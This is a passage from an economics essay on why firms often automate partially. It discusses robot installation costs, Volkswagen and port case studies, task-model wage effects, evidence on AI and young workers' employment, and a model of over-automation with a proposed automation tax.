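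Fornino and Manera fitted the model to robot use in 13 US manufacturing sectors between 2010 and 2014. Robot use responded little to falling prices over that period, so the model matches the data only if installation costs are high. Figures from the Boston Consulting Group suggest that such costs are realistic. In 2014, a typical spot-welding robot in the US car industry cost $33,000, but programming, safety barriers, sensors and project management brought the total to $133,000. These other costs were about three times the price of the robot. The model, which was not fitted to these figures, implies a ratio of 3.3.

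The table gives the predicted loss of manufacturing employment when one factor at a time changes by 70%.

| Change | Fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Robots cost 70% less to buy | 0.11% |
| Adjustment costs fall by 70% | About 1% |
| Labour's productivity relative to robots falls by 70% | About 20% |

These simulations may understate the losses. In the published version, Fornino and Manera (2022) associate one more robot per thousand employees with a 0.01% to 0.12% fall in employment, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate from actual local labour markets is 0.2%.

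The calibration also supports the argument about peaks less than it first appears to. In the fitted model, firms own so few robots that they can nearly always use them all, and the formula for the maximum stock has no term for swings in demand. The cost of installing and replacing robots limits their use in the 2014 data, much like integration friction in the quadratic example, so firms would stop short of full automation even if demand were steady. Swings in demand start to matter once a firm has enough robots that some would stand idle in a slack month.

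The same caution applies to Fornino and Manera's prediction that firms will hire workers in short "bursts" when demand is high and let them go soon afterwards. The prediction comes from a separate simulation in which robots already do most of the work, with values chosen to illustrate the mechanism. In the example factory, such a change would eliminate the 60 year-round jobs and leave only the 40 three-month jobs.

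### Car assembly

The car industry automated the making of parts long before the assembly of cars. In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens cites a 1950s study that estimated that machines at Daimler-Benz already did 60% to 80% of the steps in machining metal parts. Assembly remained largely manual. At Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, which opened in 1951, a line almost 400 metres long made engine blocks with one supervisor and two maintenance workers. Such lines suited long runs of identical parts but became a handicap when customers wanted more variety.

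Toyota's output was low and volatile for nearly two decades before its sales took off in the mid-1960s. The company fitted its machines with simple devices, such as switches that stopped them when something went wrong, so that workers could do other jobs while the machines ran. According to Jürgens, the aim was to make labour more flexible, not to reduce it. This fits Fornino and Manera's argument, although Toyota differed from Ford in many other ways.

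Engineers have also tried to calculate the cheapest degree of automation directly. *A Comparative Study of Automation Strategies at Volkswagen* (Wessel and Gorlach, 2008) examined final assembly lines in Germany and South Africa. For each of three groups of operations, level 1 was the most automated version, and each further level made one more station manual. The table shows the level with the lowest unit cost.

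| Line | Doors, tailgate and cockpit (5 levels) | Power train and windows (5 levels) | Trim, bumpers, wheels and battery (7 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf, Wolfsburg | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Touran, Wolfsburg | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Golf, South Africa | 5 (manual) | 5 (manual) | 7 (manual) |

A mixture of automated and manual stations was cheapest in five of the six German cases. In South Africa, where labour cost less, manual work was cheapest in every case. The main Wolfsburg line used level 1 for everything, so by this calculation two of the three groups were too highly automated. This may not have been unusual, since in 2001 the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, reported that 36% of companies with experience of automated systems thought they had automated too much.

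The textbook cost curve behind such studies has a single lowest point, as in the quadratic example, but the Volkswagen figures don't all follow that shape. For the power train and windows in Wolfsburg, cost rises from level 1 to level 2, falls until level 4 and then rises again. Testing one change at a time would have missed the cheapest arrangement, as with chains of AI steps.

The figures were calculated from staffing, working times and equipment costs at existing plants, not measured by changing a line and recording the result. The published unit costs also move in steps of exactly €0.10, starting from €1.00, so they look more like rankings than actual costs. Readers can use them to identify the cheapest level of automation, but probably not to estimate how much a wrong choice would cost.

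The Volkswagen analysis also estimated how many workers each line would need if output changed by 20%. When output falls, the power train and windows group in Wolfsburg needs 34 workers instead of 42 if the work is manual, and 7 instead of 8 if it is highly automated. The analysis counts the automated line as more flexible because its workforce hardly changes. By Fornino and Manera's reasoning, the manual line is more flexible because the plant can stop paying eight people, but this is true only if the plant can lay them off and rehire them cheaply.

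Product variety is another source of changing demand, and a machine may have to be reset for each version of a product. *A cost model for determining an optimal automation level* (Windmark, Gabrielson and colleagues, 2012) models batch production of this kind. Suppose a machine saves $2 a part but costs $1,000 to reset for each batch. It saves money only on batches of more than 500 parts. A factory that makes 10,000 parts a year gains $10,000 from the machine if it makes them in 10 batches, but loses $20,000 if it makes them in 40.

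The Volkswagen calculations leave out variety, but Gorlach and Wessel (2007), in *Case Study*, reported a trend towards less automation in final assembly for reasons of flexibility and economy.

The best-known recent retreat from automation was Tesla's in 2018. After months of trying to increase Model 3 production through heavy automation, the company hired thousands of workers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Fornino and Manera present this as a real example of their mechanism, but the case supports only half of the mechanism. Tesla did find robots slow to install and people quick to hire, but it had a backlog of orders, so it was not worried about idle machines. Its robots were also hard to adapt to the tasks, so they may not have been good enough.

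### Container terminals

Ports are a better test of the argument about demand, because ships arrive unevenly and dockers can't unload them before they arrive. Operators usually call a terminal semi-automated if machines stack containers in the yard but people drive the vehicles between the yard and the ships. In a fully automated terminal, those vehicles drive themselves, but people still do some of the work at the cranes that load and unload the ships.

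According to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), the International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity. Automation cut labour costs but raised equipment costs, so the total depended on local wages and on how much labour the machines replaced. The International Transport Workers' Federation (2025) put the share of container ports that are highly automated at about 7%, which is not directly comparable with the 4% figure because it counts ports, not capacity.

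The Forum's advice closely matches the two-season factory example. Terminals with steady traffic suit heavy automation, while those with fluctuating traffic do better with less automation. Larger ships have raised the peaks in traffic, so the Forum recommends flexible labour arrangements, such as a pool of dockers who work wherever ships have arrived.

*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, suggests that size matters as well as steadiness. One interviewee estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to earn a return on automated equipment. A few ports and operators said it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, by which time the equipment may need replacing. For example, equipment that would pay for itself in 15 years at full volume would take 20 years at three-quarters of that volume, if savings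 are proportional to the number of containers.

The two reports differ on whether transshipment ports, where containers move from one ship to another, suit automation. The Forum considers them poor candidates because their traffic is volatile. People interviewed by GAO considered them good candidates because the work is simpler, and officials in Singapore said transshipment was a key reason for automating. Both views may be right for different ports, since a very large hub can have enough traffic to keep its machines busy even in a slow month.

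GAO also gives direct evidence that installation is costly. One American operator rebuilt its terminals over ten years and had to shut down for part of that time. Another said it might not have automated if it had not acquired empty land next door. But some manual work remains because union agreements require a minimum number of workers or reserve certain jobs for them.

GAO found no usable data on the effects of automation, so its findings on performance come from interviews. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. The operator that rebuilt its terminals said they had doubled their capacity and become the most productive in the country, although the automated machines broke down more often than conventional ones.

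The most widely quoted figures are also opinions, from a 2017 McKinsey survey of port executives, suppliers and other experts. According to APM Research Lab, respondents put the saving in operating costs at 15% to 35% and the loss of productivity at 7% to 15%. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* adds that the return on capital at some automated ports was up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8%. Returns can fall even when operating costs do, if the equipment is expensive enough. A terminal that spends $100 million a year on operations and saves 25% could spend up to about $245 million on extra equipment and still earn an 8% return over 20 years, before counting any lost traffic.

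Studies that measure port performance more directly do not settle whether full automation improves it. ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals* describes a review of academic research and industry data which found that automation had tended to reduce productivity, and that operators still prefer semi-automated terminals because these terminals handle containers faster. PierNext's *The past, the present and especially the future of automation*, from the Port of Barcelona, mentions studies of container moves per hour at European terminals that cast doubt on the advantages of full automation.

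On the other side, a report by port employers, described by APM Research Lab, found that automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach handled containers twice as fast as conventional ones. The employers had a stake in the result, and their data cover January 2020 to February 2022, when traffic was unusual. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that early adopters underestimated some benefits, including lower labour costs and an end to disruptions from labour disputes. The risk of strikes makes dock labour somewhat less flexible than the model assumes.

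The port evidence is therefore stronger for partial automation than for any one explanation of it. Fully automated terminals may disappoint because traffic varies, the machines are slow, or the machines can't handle unexpected problems. Better machines would be faster and would handle unexpected problems, but traffic would still vary.

### Cheaper and more flexible robots

Cheaper robots alone would not change the argument much. The Boston Consulting Group projected that by 2025 the spot-welding robot would cost $28,000 and the complete system $104,000, so even if the robot were free, a firm would save only about a quarter of the cost. In the example factory, the same percentage saving would cut the annual cost of a machine from $30,000 to about $22,000, still more than the $15,000 a worker costs for the busy season. The total cost would have to fall by half before machines replaced workers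 in the busy season.

Robots that are easier to install and move would weaken the argument more. A robot that needs little programming and no safety barriers avoids much of the other three-quarters of the cost. If it can also do other work in the slack months, the factory no longer has to charge a full year's cost to three months of production. Firms whose busy seasons differ could also share robots through a rental market, but this would not help toy makers that all need extra robots before Christmas.

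The calibrated model gives only a rough idea of how much this would matter in 2026 because it uses data on industrial robot arms from 2010 to 2014. It predicts small job losses if only adjustment costs fall. But Fornino and Manera find that improvements in robots reinforce one another, so making robots both easier to install and much more productive could replace far more workers than either change alone.

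AI software already largely avoids this problem. A firm that rents a language model and pays by use can process three times as many documents on Monday as on Sunday, without paying for idle capacity on Sunday. This can reverse the division of work in the example factory. A hospital with salaried radiologists could have them read the usual number of scans and use software for the overflow on busy days.

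## Effects on employment, wages and productivity

When software takes over part of a hospital's scan reading, radiologists lose some of their work, which economists call the displacement effect. But each reading also gets cheaper, and lower costs lead to higher output, which takes more labour in the tasks that people still do. This is called the productivity effect.

### Large displacement and small savings

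Acemoglu and colleagues compare the two effects in a simple version of the task model, in which no group of workers can take over another group's tasks. If λ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, the percentage change in a group's wage is

(growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost)/λ

Wages rise on average in proportion to productivity. When machines take over some of one group's tasks, productivity rises by

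group's share of national income × share of its tasks automated × cost saving on those tasks

Suppose a group earns 10% of national income and loses 10% of its tasks, all workers together earn 60%, and λ is 1.

| | Machines save 2% of the cost | Machines save 30% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +0.02% | +0.3% |
| Displaced group's wage | −8.3% | −7.8% |
| Other workers' wages | +1.7% | +2.2% |

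The displaced group loses about 8% whether the machines save a little or 30%, but the productivity gain is 15 times as large when they save 30%. Other workers gain even when the saving is tiny, because firms in the model can buy as many machines as they want at a fixed price. Output therefore grows, and the labour that machines cannot replace becomes scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation that saves little "so-so". It happens when people were already good at the task or when the machine is only slightly cheaper than they are.

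A firm that chooses its degree of automation well will usually end up with some so-so automation. Where the cost of automation rises smoothly, the last bit that a firm automates saves it almost nothing. In the first hospital example, automating the first tenth of the reading time left the hospital $30,000 better off. Automating the fourth tenth left it only $5,000 better off but displaced just as much work.

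Later improvements can make up for this. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better machines always raise real wages if they improve only tasks that machines already do. If the price of the software for the fourth tenth fell from $35,000 to $5,000, the hospital would save another $30,000 a year and radiologists would lose no more work. But the same fall in prices would probably make the fifth tenth worth automating too.

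In US data on 500 groups of workers, Acemoglu and colleagues find that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person by 8.2%. New tasks had the opposite effect, with an extra 10% raising relative wages by 8.5% and hours by 26%. These comparisons between groups leave out any gain that automation brought to all workers alike, and they don't measure how far firms automated each task.

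### Automating the last part

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) studies what changes when machines can do all of a task instead of only part of it. He models a task with two parts, neither of which is much use without the other. Within each part, people and machines are substitutes. Machines can do only the first part under partial automation, but can do both under full automation.

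Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who can each do one unit of either part in a day. If the firm completes T₁ units of the first part and T₂ of the second, it produces

2/(1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

reports, which sell for $400 each. Workers earn what one more worker would add to sales.

| Machine capacity (units a day) | Reports, machines do first part only | Daily pay | Reports, machines can do both parts | Daily pay |
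|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | $200 | 50 | $200 |
| 100 | 100 | $200 | 100 | $200 |
| 300 | 150 | $450 | 200 | $200 |
| 900 | 180 | $648 | 500 | $200 |

Until machine capacity reaches 100 units, workers move to the second part as machines take over the first, and their pay stays the same. Beyond that point, all the workers do the second part, and adding machines makes human work scarcer relative to machine work, so pay rises towards a limit of $800. If machines with a capacity of 900 units become able to do the second part as well, output rises from 180 reports to 500, but pay falls from $648 to $200 and the workers' share of sales from 90% to 10%. Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation of a job can raise labour income.

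The full reversal requires machines to be perfect substitutes for people. Growiec shows that if machines are slightly imperfect substitutes, wages keep growing under full automation, but more slowly than output.

Growiec's argument about employment is weaker. He lets people choose how much to work, and finds that they work more under partial automation and less under full automation, until nobody works. He calls this technological unemployment. But in his example a single household supplies the labour and also receives everything the machines produce, and it stops working because it is rich enough to choose not to. With the same preferences, someone who owned no machines would work as many hours as before. Growiec also assumes that every worker can do every part, and concedes that unemployment could otherwise appear under partial automation.

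Partial automation can also eliminate jobs when customers do not want much more of the product. In the example, the price stays at $400 however many reports the firm sells. If customers wanted only the original 50 reports, the firm could produce them with about 25 workers, given enough machines for the first part, and the other 75 would have to look for work elsewhere. Growiec's result therefore applies better to a whole economy, where people can spend their higher incomes on other things, than to a single occupation.

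His real-world examples don't fit the model closely. He contrasts Kodak, which employed about 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, founded by a team of fifteen. But Instagram replaced only part of what Kodak did, and it relies on phones and networks that other companies' workers build. He also describes Amazon as delivering books without human input, although its warehouses employ hundreds of thousands of people.

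### Expert and inexpert work

Two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks and fare very differently. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work that computers took over. Much of what accounting clerks lost was basic bookkeeping, and their remaining work was mostly solving problems. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves.

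| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After adjusting for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their numbers almost tripled. Autor and Thompson's explanation assumes that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines do not, and that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can. When a machine takes over the most expert task, more people qualify for the job and its pay falls. When it takes over the simple tasks, fewer people qualify for the remaining work and its pay rises.

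One study compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. It measured the expertise each task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. A tenth of a standard deviation increase in required expertise predicts about 1.8% higher pay and 5% lower employment, while a 10% increase in the number of tasks predicts about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment.

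Other forces could explain part of these associations. The growth of warehousing, for example, could have created jobs for inventory clerks even without computers. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employment may have fallen in some occupations because customers had all the output they wanted, not because too few people qualified. Even so, the amount of automation alone can't easily explain why pay and employment moved in opposite directions. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) apply the argument to an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks. If the lost tasks are expert ones, employment rises and wages stay level or fall. If they are inexpert, wages rise and employment stays level or falls.

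Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that automating some tasks makes skill at the remaining ones more valuable. Their historical example is cotton weaving in the nineteenth-century United States. Power looms wove the cloth, but weavers still had to replace empty bobbins and mend broken threads. As machines took over more of the work, each weaver tended more looms.

A faster weaver adds more output when each weaver tends more looms. If she is 25% faster than the rest, she can tend two and a half looms when the others tend two, which adds half a loom's output, but ten when the others tend eight, which adds two looms' output. Over the century, the labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98%, and Bessen and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the fall to better workers. Weavers' real pay rose substantially.

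For modern evidence, the study used online job advertisements to find firms that suddenly hired many more software developers, and treated this hiring as a sign of investment in the firm's own software. Afterwards, these firms asked for more skills of every kind and offered higher pay to most groups, including people without degrees. The firms may have differed from others in ways that the controls missed, and the workers they advertised for may have differed from those they hired. The method also cannot measure how much of anyone's work the software took over.

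### AI assistants and unevenly exposed jobs

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) measured the effect of an AI assistant on 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents' company introduced the assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. It increased the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

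The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour, so they spent 13% less time on each, which makes the degree of automation about 0.13 by the definition used here. This is one of the few direct measurements of that degree. However, the software predates ChatGPT, and the study measured the agents' output but not how many agents the company would need in the long run.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Menaka Hampole, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues study employment across many firms between 2010 and 2023. They find that demand for a job falls when its tasks are more exposed to AI on average. For the same average exposure, demand falls less if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

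In a hypothetical example, two analysts each have ten equal tasks. AI saves the first analyst 30% of the time on every task. It takes over three of the second analyst's tasks completely and cannot help with the other seven. Both jobs have a degree of automation of 0.3, but only the second analyst can spend the saved time on tasks that AI cannot help with. The researchers used differences in firms' earlier hiring practices to separate the effect of AI from other changes.

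The study also found that firms using AI grew, which largely offset the lower demand for exposed occupations, so the effect on total employment was small. However, most of the study period came before chatbots, and the study measured which tasks AI could affect, not how many hours it saved.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known recent evidence on employment. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, for firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The latest version, from August, has data through June 2026.

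They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, and this gap has grown from 15% in July 2025. There is no such gap among experienced workers.

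The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than more departures. Two reports are consistent with this. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Anthropic sells Claude, and neither it nor the companies interviewed are typical employers.

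It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
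| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half, and the rest could be chance. Education's share may mean that the market for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is best at the sort of knowledge people learn at university. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the adjustment is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

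There are other reasons for doubt. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although by November 2022 their relative positions were about the same as before the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an article on the update, traces that difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

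In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either group in the summer of 2026. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

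The two results are compatible. Young people may be taking jobs in less exposed occupations, where their employment grew, and in the ADP data their total employment fell by only about 2%. If so, AI has so far affected which jobs young people get more than whether they find work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in both sources, but may earn less for years.

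Young people's employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but not where they use it as a complement to their own work. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The effect shrank steadily with age. Employment among workers over 40 was slightly higher where people used AI more as a complement.

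This seems to conflict with the customer-support study, in which beginners gained most from AI, but a company whose beginners learn faster can also manage with fewer of them. Another possible explanation, based on Autor and Thompson's argument, is that AI takes over the simple tasks firms used to give to juniors, leaving work that requires more experience. But that should also raise pay for experienced workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has hardly adjusted so far.

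### Measuring automation by how people use AI

The labels "automation" and "augmentation" come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic has Claude classify samples of its own conversations. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the task, and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude. In the first report, from February 2025, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% augmentation. By September 2025, conversations in the chat product were split about evenly, while 77% of use through the API, which lets businesses build Claude into their own software, was automation.

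The newest report, Anthropic (2026), puts more weight on a scale of autonomy, which rates how much Claude decides for itself from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, a tool that works through tasks by itself, score 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in the chat product and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the same kind of task to Claude Code, and the rest because they use it for different tasks. To produce a blog post, for example, the median chat or Cowork user exchanges 13 rounds of messages with Claude, while the median Claude Code user writes one prompt.

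Autonomy differs from the degree of automation. Suppose writing a post by hand takes four hours. One person gives Claude a single prompt and then spends three hours correcting the draft. Another spends half an hour exchanging messages with Claude and publishes the result. The index would rate the first conversation as more automated, even though the first person saved 25% of the time and the second saved 87.5%. Similar problems made the engineers' scales of authority a poor guide to labour.

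The index also doesn't cover what happens outside the conversation, including work that people do without AI and any checking they do afterwards. That checking can take a lot of time. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. The numbers for each product can also change when people switch products, even if their work stays the same. The Decoder reports that coding, still the most common use in February 2026, was moving from the chat product to the API.

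Occupations with high automation scores are also the ones where people use Claude most. The average occupation in the top group accounts for 0.73% of conversations, compared with 0.05% in the bottom group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for total use in their payroll regression, and automation still has its own negative effect on young workers' employment. So how people use AI seems to matter, not just how much they use it. But the result does not show whether an employer that automates 80% of a task hires fewer young people than one that automates 40%. Answering that would require data on hours saved and later employment in the same firms, and no study described here measures both.

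In a survey of about 9,700 regular users, Anthropic found that over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Those who delegated the most to AI were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. These forecasts are no substitute for measured effects on workers. Around 30% of the respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and people who expect AI to threaten their jobs may be less likely to use it or to answer a survey about it.

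### From one task to the whole economy

Economists can estimate AI's effect on national productivity by adding up the savings from each task. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) uses the logic of the productivity formula above to estimate this effect over ten years. Based on exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, it estimates that about 20% of US work is exposed to AI. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of exposed visual work. Acemoglu applies that rate to all exposed work and estimates that automation would be cost-effective for 4.6% of all US work.

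Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task by averaging the results of two early experiments, one of them the customer-support study. The average saving was 27% of labour costs, which is about 14.4% of total costs because firms also pay for buildings and equipment. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considers even this estimate too high because the experiments used fairly easy tasks, and his preferred upper limit is about 0.53%.

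The result is very sensitive to both numbers. The table keeps exposure at 20% and uses three adoption rates from Svanberg and colleagues.

| Share of exposed work automated | Productivity gain if AI saves 27% of labour costs | If it saves 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (each firm builds its own system) | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 49% (firms pay only for a small team) | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 88% (the whole economy shares a system) | 2.5% | 5.0% |

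The first row is hard to defend for language tasks in 2026 because most firms rent a shared model, and the second row fits them better. The 27% saving also comes from assistants that made people somewhat faster, while current agents can finish some tasks that would take an expert hours. A realistic estimate should therefore be well above 0.66%, but how far above depends on how much time people spend checking the agents' work.

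The estimate is also inconsistent, because it multiplies the share of work for which full automation would pay (23%) by the saving from partial automation (27%). Firms that can automate part of a task will adopt AI more often, but may save less each time. A consistent estimate would multiply the share of work that firms automate, fully or partly, by their average saving on that work after paying for the AI. The formula uses this net saving, so counting only the saved wages would overstate the gain. The hospital that automated 40% of its reading spent more than half of the saved wages on software.

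Anthropic's 2026 *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models a much wider range of outcomes for the US economy in 2030, from business as usual to growth faster than any in history. In scenarios where growth is at most about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry. In the fastest-growth scenarios, wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers. These results follow from assumptions about AI's abilities and adoption, which users of the model can change, and are not forecasts.

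If normal growth is 2% a year, doubling it would add about 20% to output over ten years. The largest entry in the table adds 5%. To reach 20% through savings on existing tasks alone, firms would need to halve total costs on 40% of all work. That would require AI to do far more than Acemoglu assumed, though not necessarily more than today's agents can do on some software tasks. AI could also raise growth in ways the formula leaves out, by speeding up research or making new products possible.

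The simple multiplication also becomes less reliable as automation spreads, because it leaves out bottlenecks. In the example based on Growiec's model, tripling machine capacity from 300 to 900 units raised output by 20% when people still had to do one part of the work, and by 150% when machines could do both parts. Very fast growth may therefore depend on automating the last human parts of many tasks. In the example, wages stopped rising when the last human part was automated.

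## When firms' best choices add up to too much automation

In the models so far, the firm that automates a position keeps the whole saving and bears the whole cost. But a laid-off worker also spends less, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas), the source of the quadratic example, models how far firms automate when each counts only its own share of the lost sales.

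### Lost customers

As before, a worker costs 100, a machine costs 30 and *k* is 100, all in thousands of dollars a year, so automating a position saves 70 before integration. Suppose displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products. Each automated position then takes 0.5 × 0.7 × 100, or 35, out of the sector's sales. Call this loss ℓ. If *N* equal firms share the customers, the firm that automates the position loses only ℓ/N. It therefore chooses the first of these rates, while the second gives the highest profit for all the firms together:

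each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N)/k

best joint choice = (s − ℓ)/k

The table compares profits with those under no automation.

| Firms in the sector | Share automated | Change in profit per position | Workers' income per original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | +$6,125 | $75,500 |
| 2 | 0.525 | +$4,594 | $63,250 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +$1,625 | $54,500 |
| Very many | 0.70 | $0 | $51,000 |

If there is only one firm, it bears the entire loss of sales and stops automating at 0.35. As the number of firms grows, each bears less of the loss it causes, so more competition leads to more automation. With very many firms, each one cuts its costs by $24,500 per position but loses $24,500 in sales because the others did the same. Owners end up no better off than if nobody had automated, and workers are much worse off.

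Even firms that foresee the loss of customer spending will automate too much, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Suppose one of 100 firms cuts its automation rate from 0.70 to 0.35 to protect the sector's customers. It gives up about $6,100 of profit per position and gets back only about $120 of the spending it has preserved. An agreement to automate less would have to cover every firm. If only half the firms acted together, they would choose a rate of 0.525, the rest would stay near 0.70, and each member would gain by leaving.

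How much the firms over-automate depends on the integration friction. If *k* were 35 or less, full automation would be best for each firm and for all of them jointly, so there would be no excess by this standard. If *k* were 70, each firm would automate everything, although joint profit would be highest if they each automated half. With no friction, firms automate too much only if a position's lost sales exceed the saving from automating it. For example, if ℓ were 100 and *s* were 70, every firm would automate fully and lose $30,000 per position.

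### A tax on each automated position

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes a harm for the part that falls on others. Here the right tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated position, or about $35,000 when there are many firms. It cuts the saving from automating a position from $70,000 to $35,000, so each firm chooses an automation share of 0.35. The firms gain only if the government returns the revenue to them in a way that does not depend on how much each one automates. Without a rebate, they would earn $6,125 less per position than with no automation.

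A universal basic income leaves the rate at 0.70. Suppose it raises every firm's sales by $10,000 per position. A firm gets that money whether it automates or not, so the next machine saves as much as before. A 20% tax on profits does not change the rate either, because the level of automation that maximises profit also maximises the 80% that firms keep. Payments that go only to displaced workers do reduce the excess, although firms would still choose 0.70. If the payments restored another 35% of lost pay, ℓ would fall by half and the best joint rate would rise to 0.525, leaving an excess of 0.175.

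In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) supports the automation tax but disputes the paper's view of basic income. He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay. The four-day week fits the model well because workers on full pay keep spending.

According to the March 2026 abstract, "only" a Pigouvian automation tax could remove the excess. The version quoted in August by Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai* says merely that such a tax can. The weaker claim is safer, because a subsidy of $35,000 for each position a firm keeps would also cut the saving from automation to $35,000, although the government would pay the subsidy, whereas firms would pay the tax.

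### Testing the demand argument

Half of workers' income is a large share for one industry. If workers spent 2% of their income on the sector's products, ℓ would be 1.4, and the two rates would be 0.70 and 0.686. Call-centre companies sell mostly to other businesses, so their own layoffs hardly affect their sales. The demand loss is large only if many industries automate together and the "sector" stands for most of the economy.

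In a whole economy, however, the $30,000 that a firm pays for a machine is also income for chip makers, builders and engineers. If they spend half of it in the sector, ℓ falls from 35 to 20 and the best joint rate rises from 0.35 to 0.50. The baseline model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas drop this assumption in an extension. With seven firms and owners who spend half their profits in the sector, each firm's rate falls only from 0.65 to 0.61. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be larger in a model with several sectors, because laid-off workers buy less of everything. But owners and machine makers would also spend across sectors, so the net effect is unclear.

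A more basic difficulty is that when spending falls, prices fall too, so buyers get the same goods for less money. Total output doesn't change because, in the baseline, a machine produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces. When there are many firms and the automation rate is 0.70 rather than 0.35, owners earn $6,125 less per position but buyers pay $12,250 less, so the two groups together gain from the extra automation. Workers lose $24,500 of income, which is more than the others gain. The harm therefore depends mainly on whether displaced workers find comparable jobs, and less on whether firms lose sales.

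*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* makes a related argument against a different forecast, Citrini Research's scenario of an economic crisis caused by AI. It says that a forecast for a whole economy has to account for prices adjusting and resources moving to other uses, and that one party's lost revenue is another's saving. This weakens the claim that over-automation harms both owners and workers. It addresses the workers' losses less well, because the resources include people, who may take years to move to other work.

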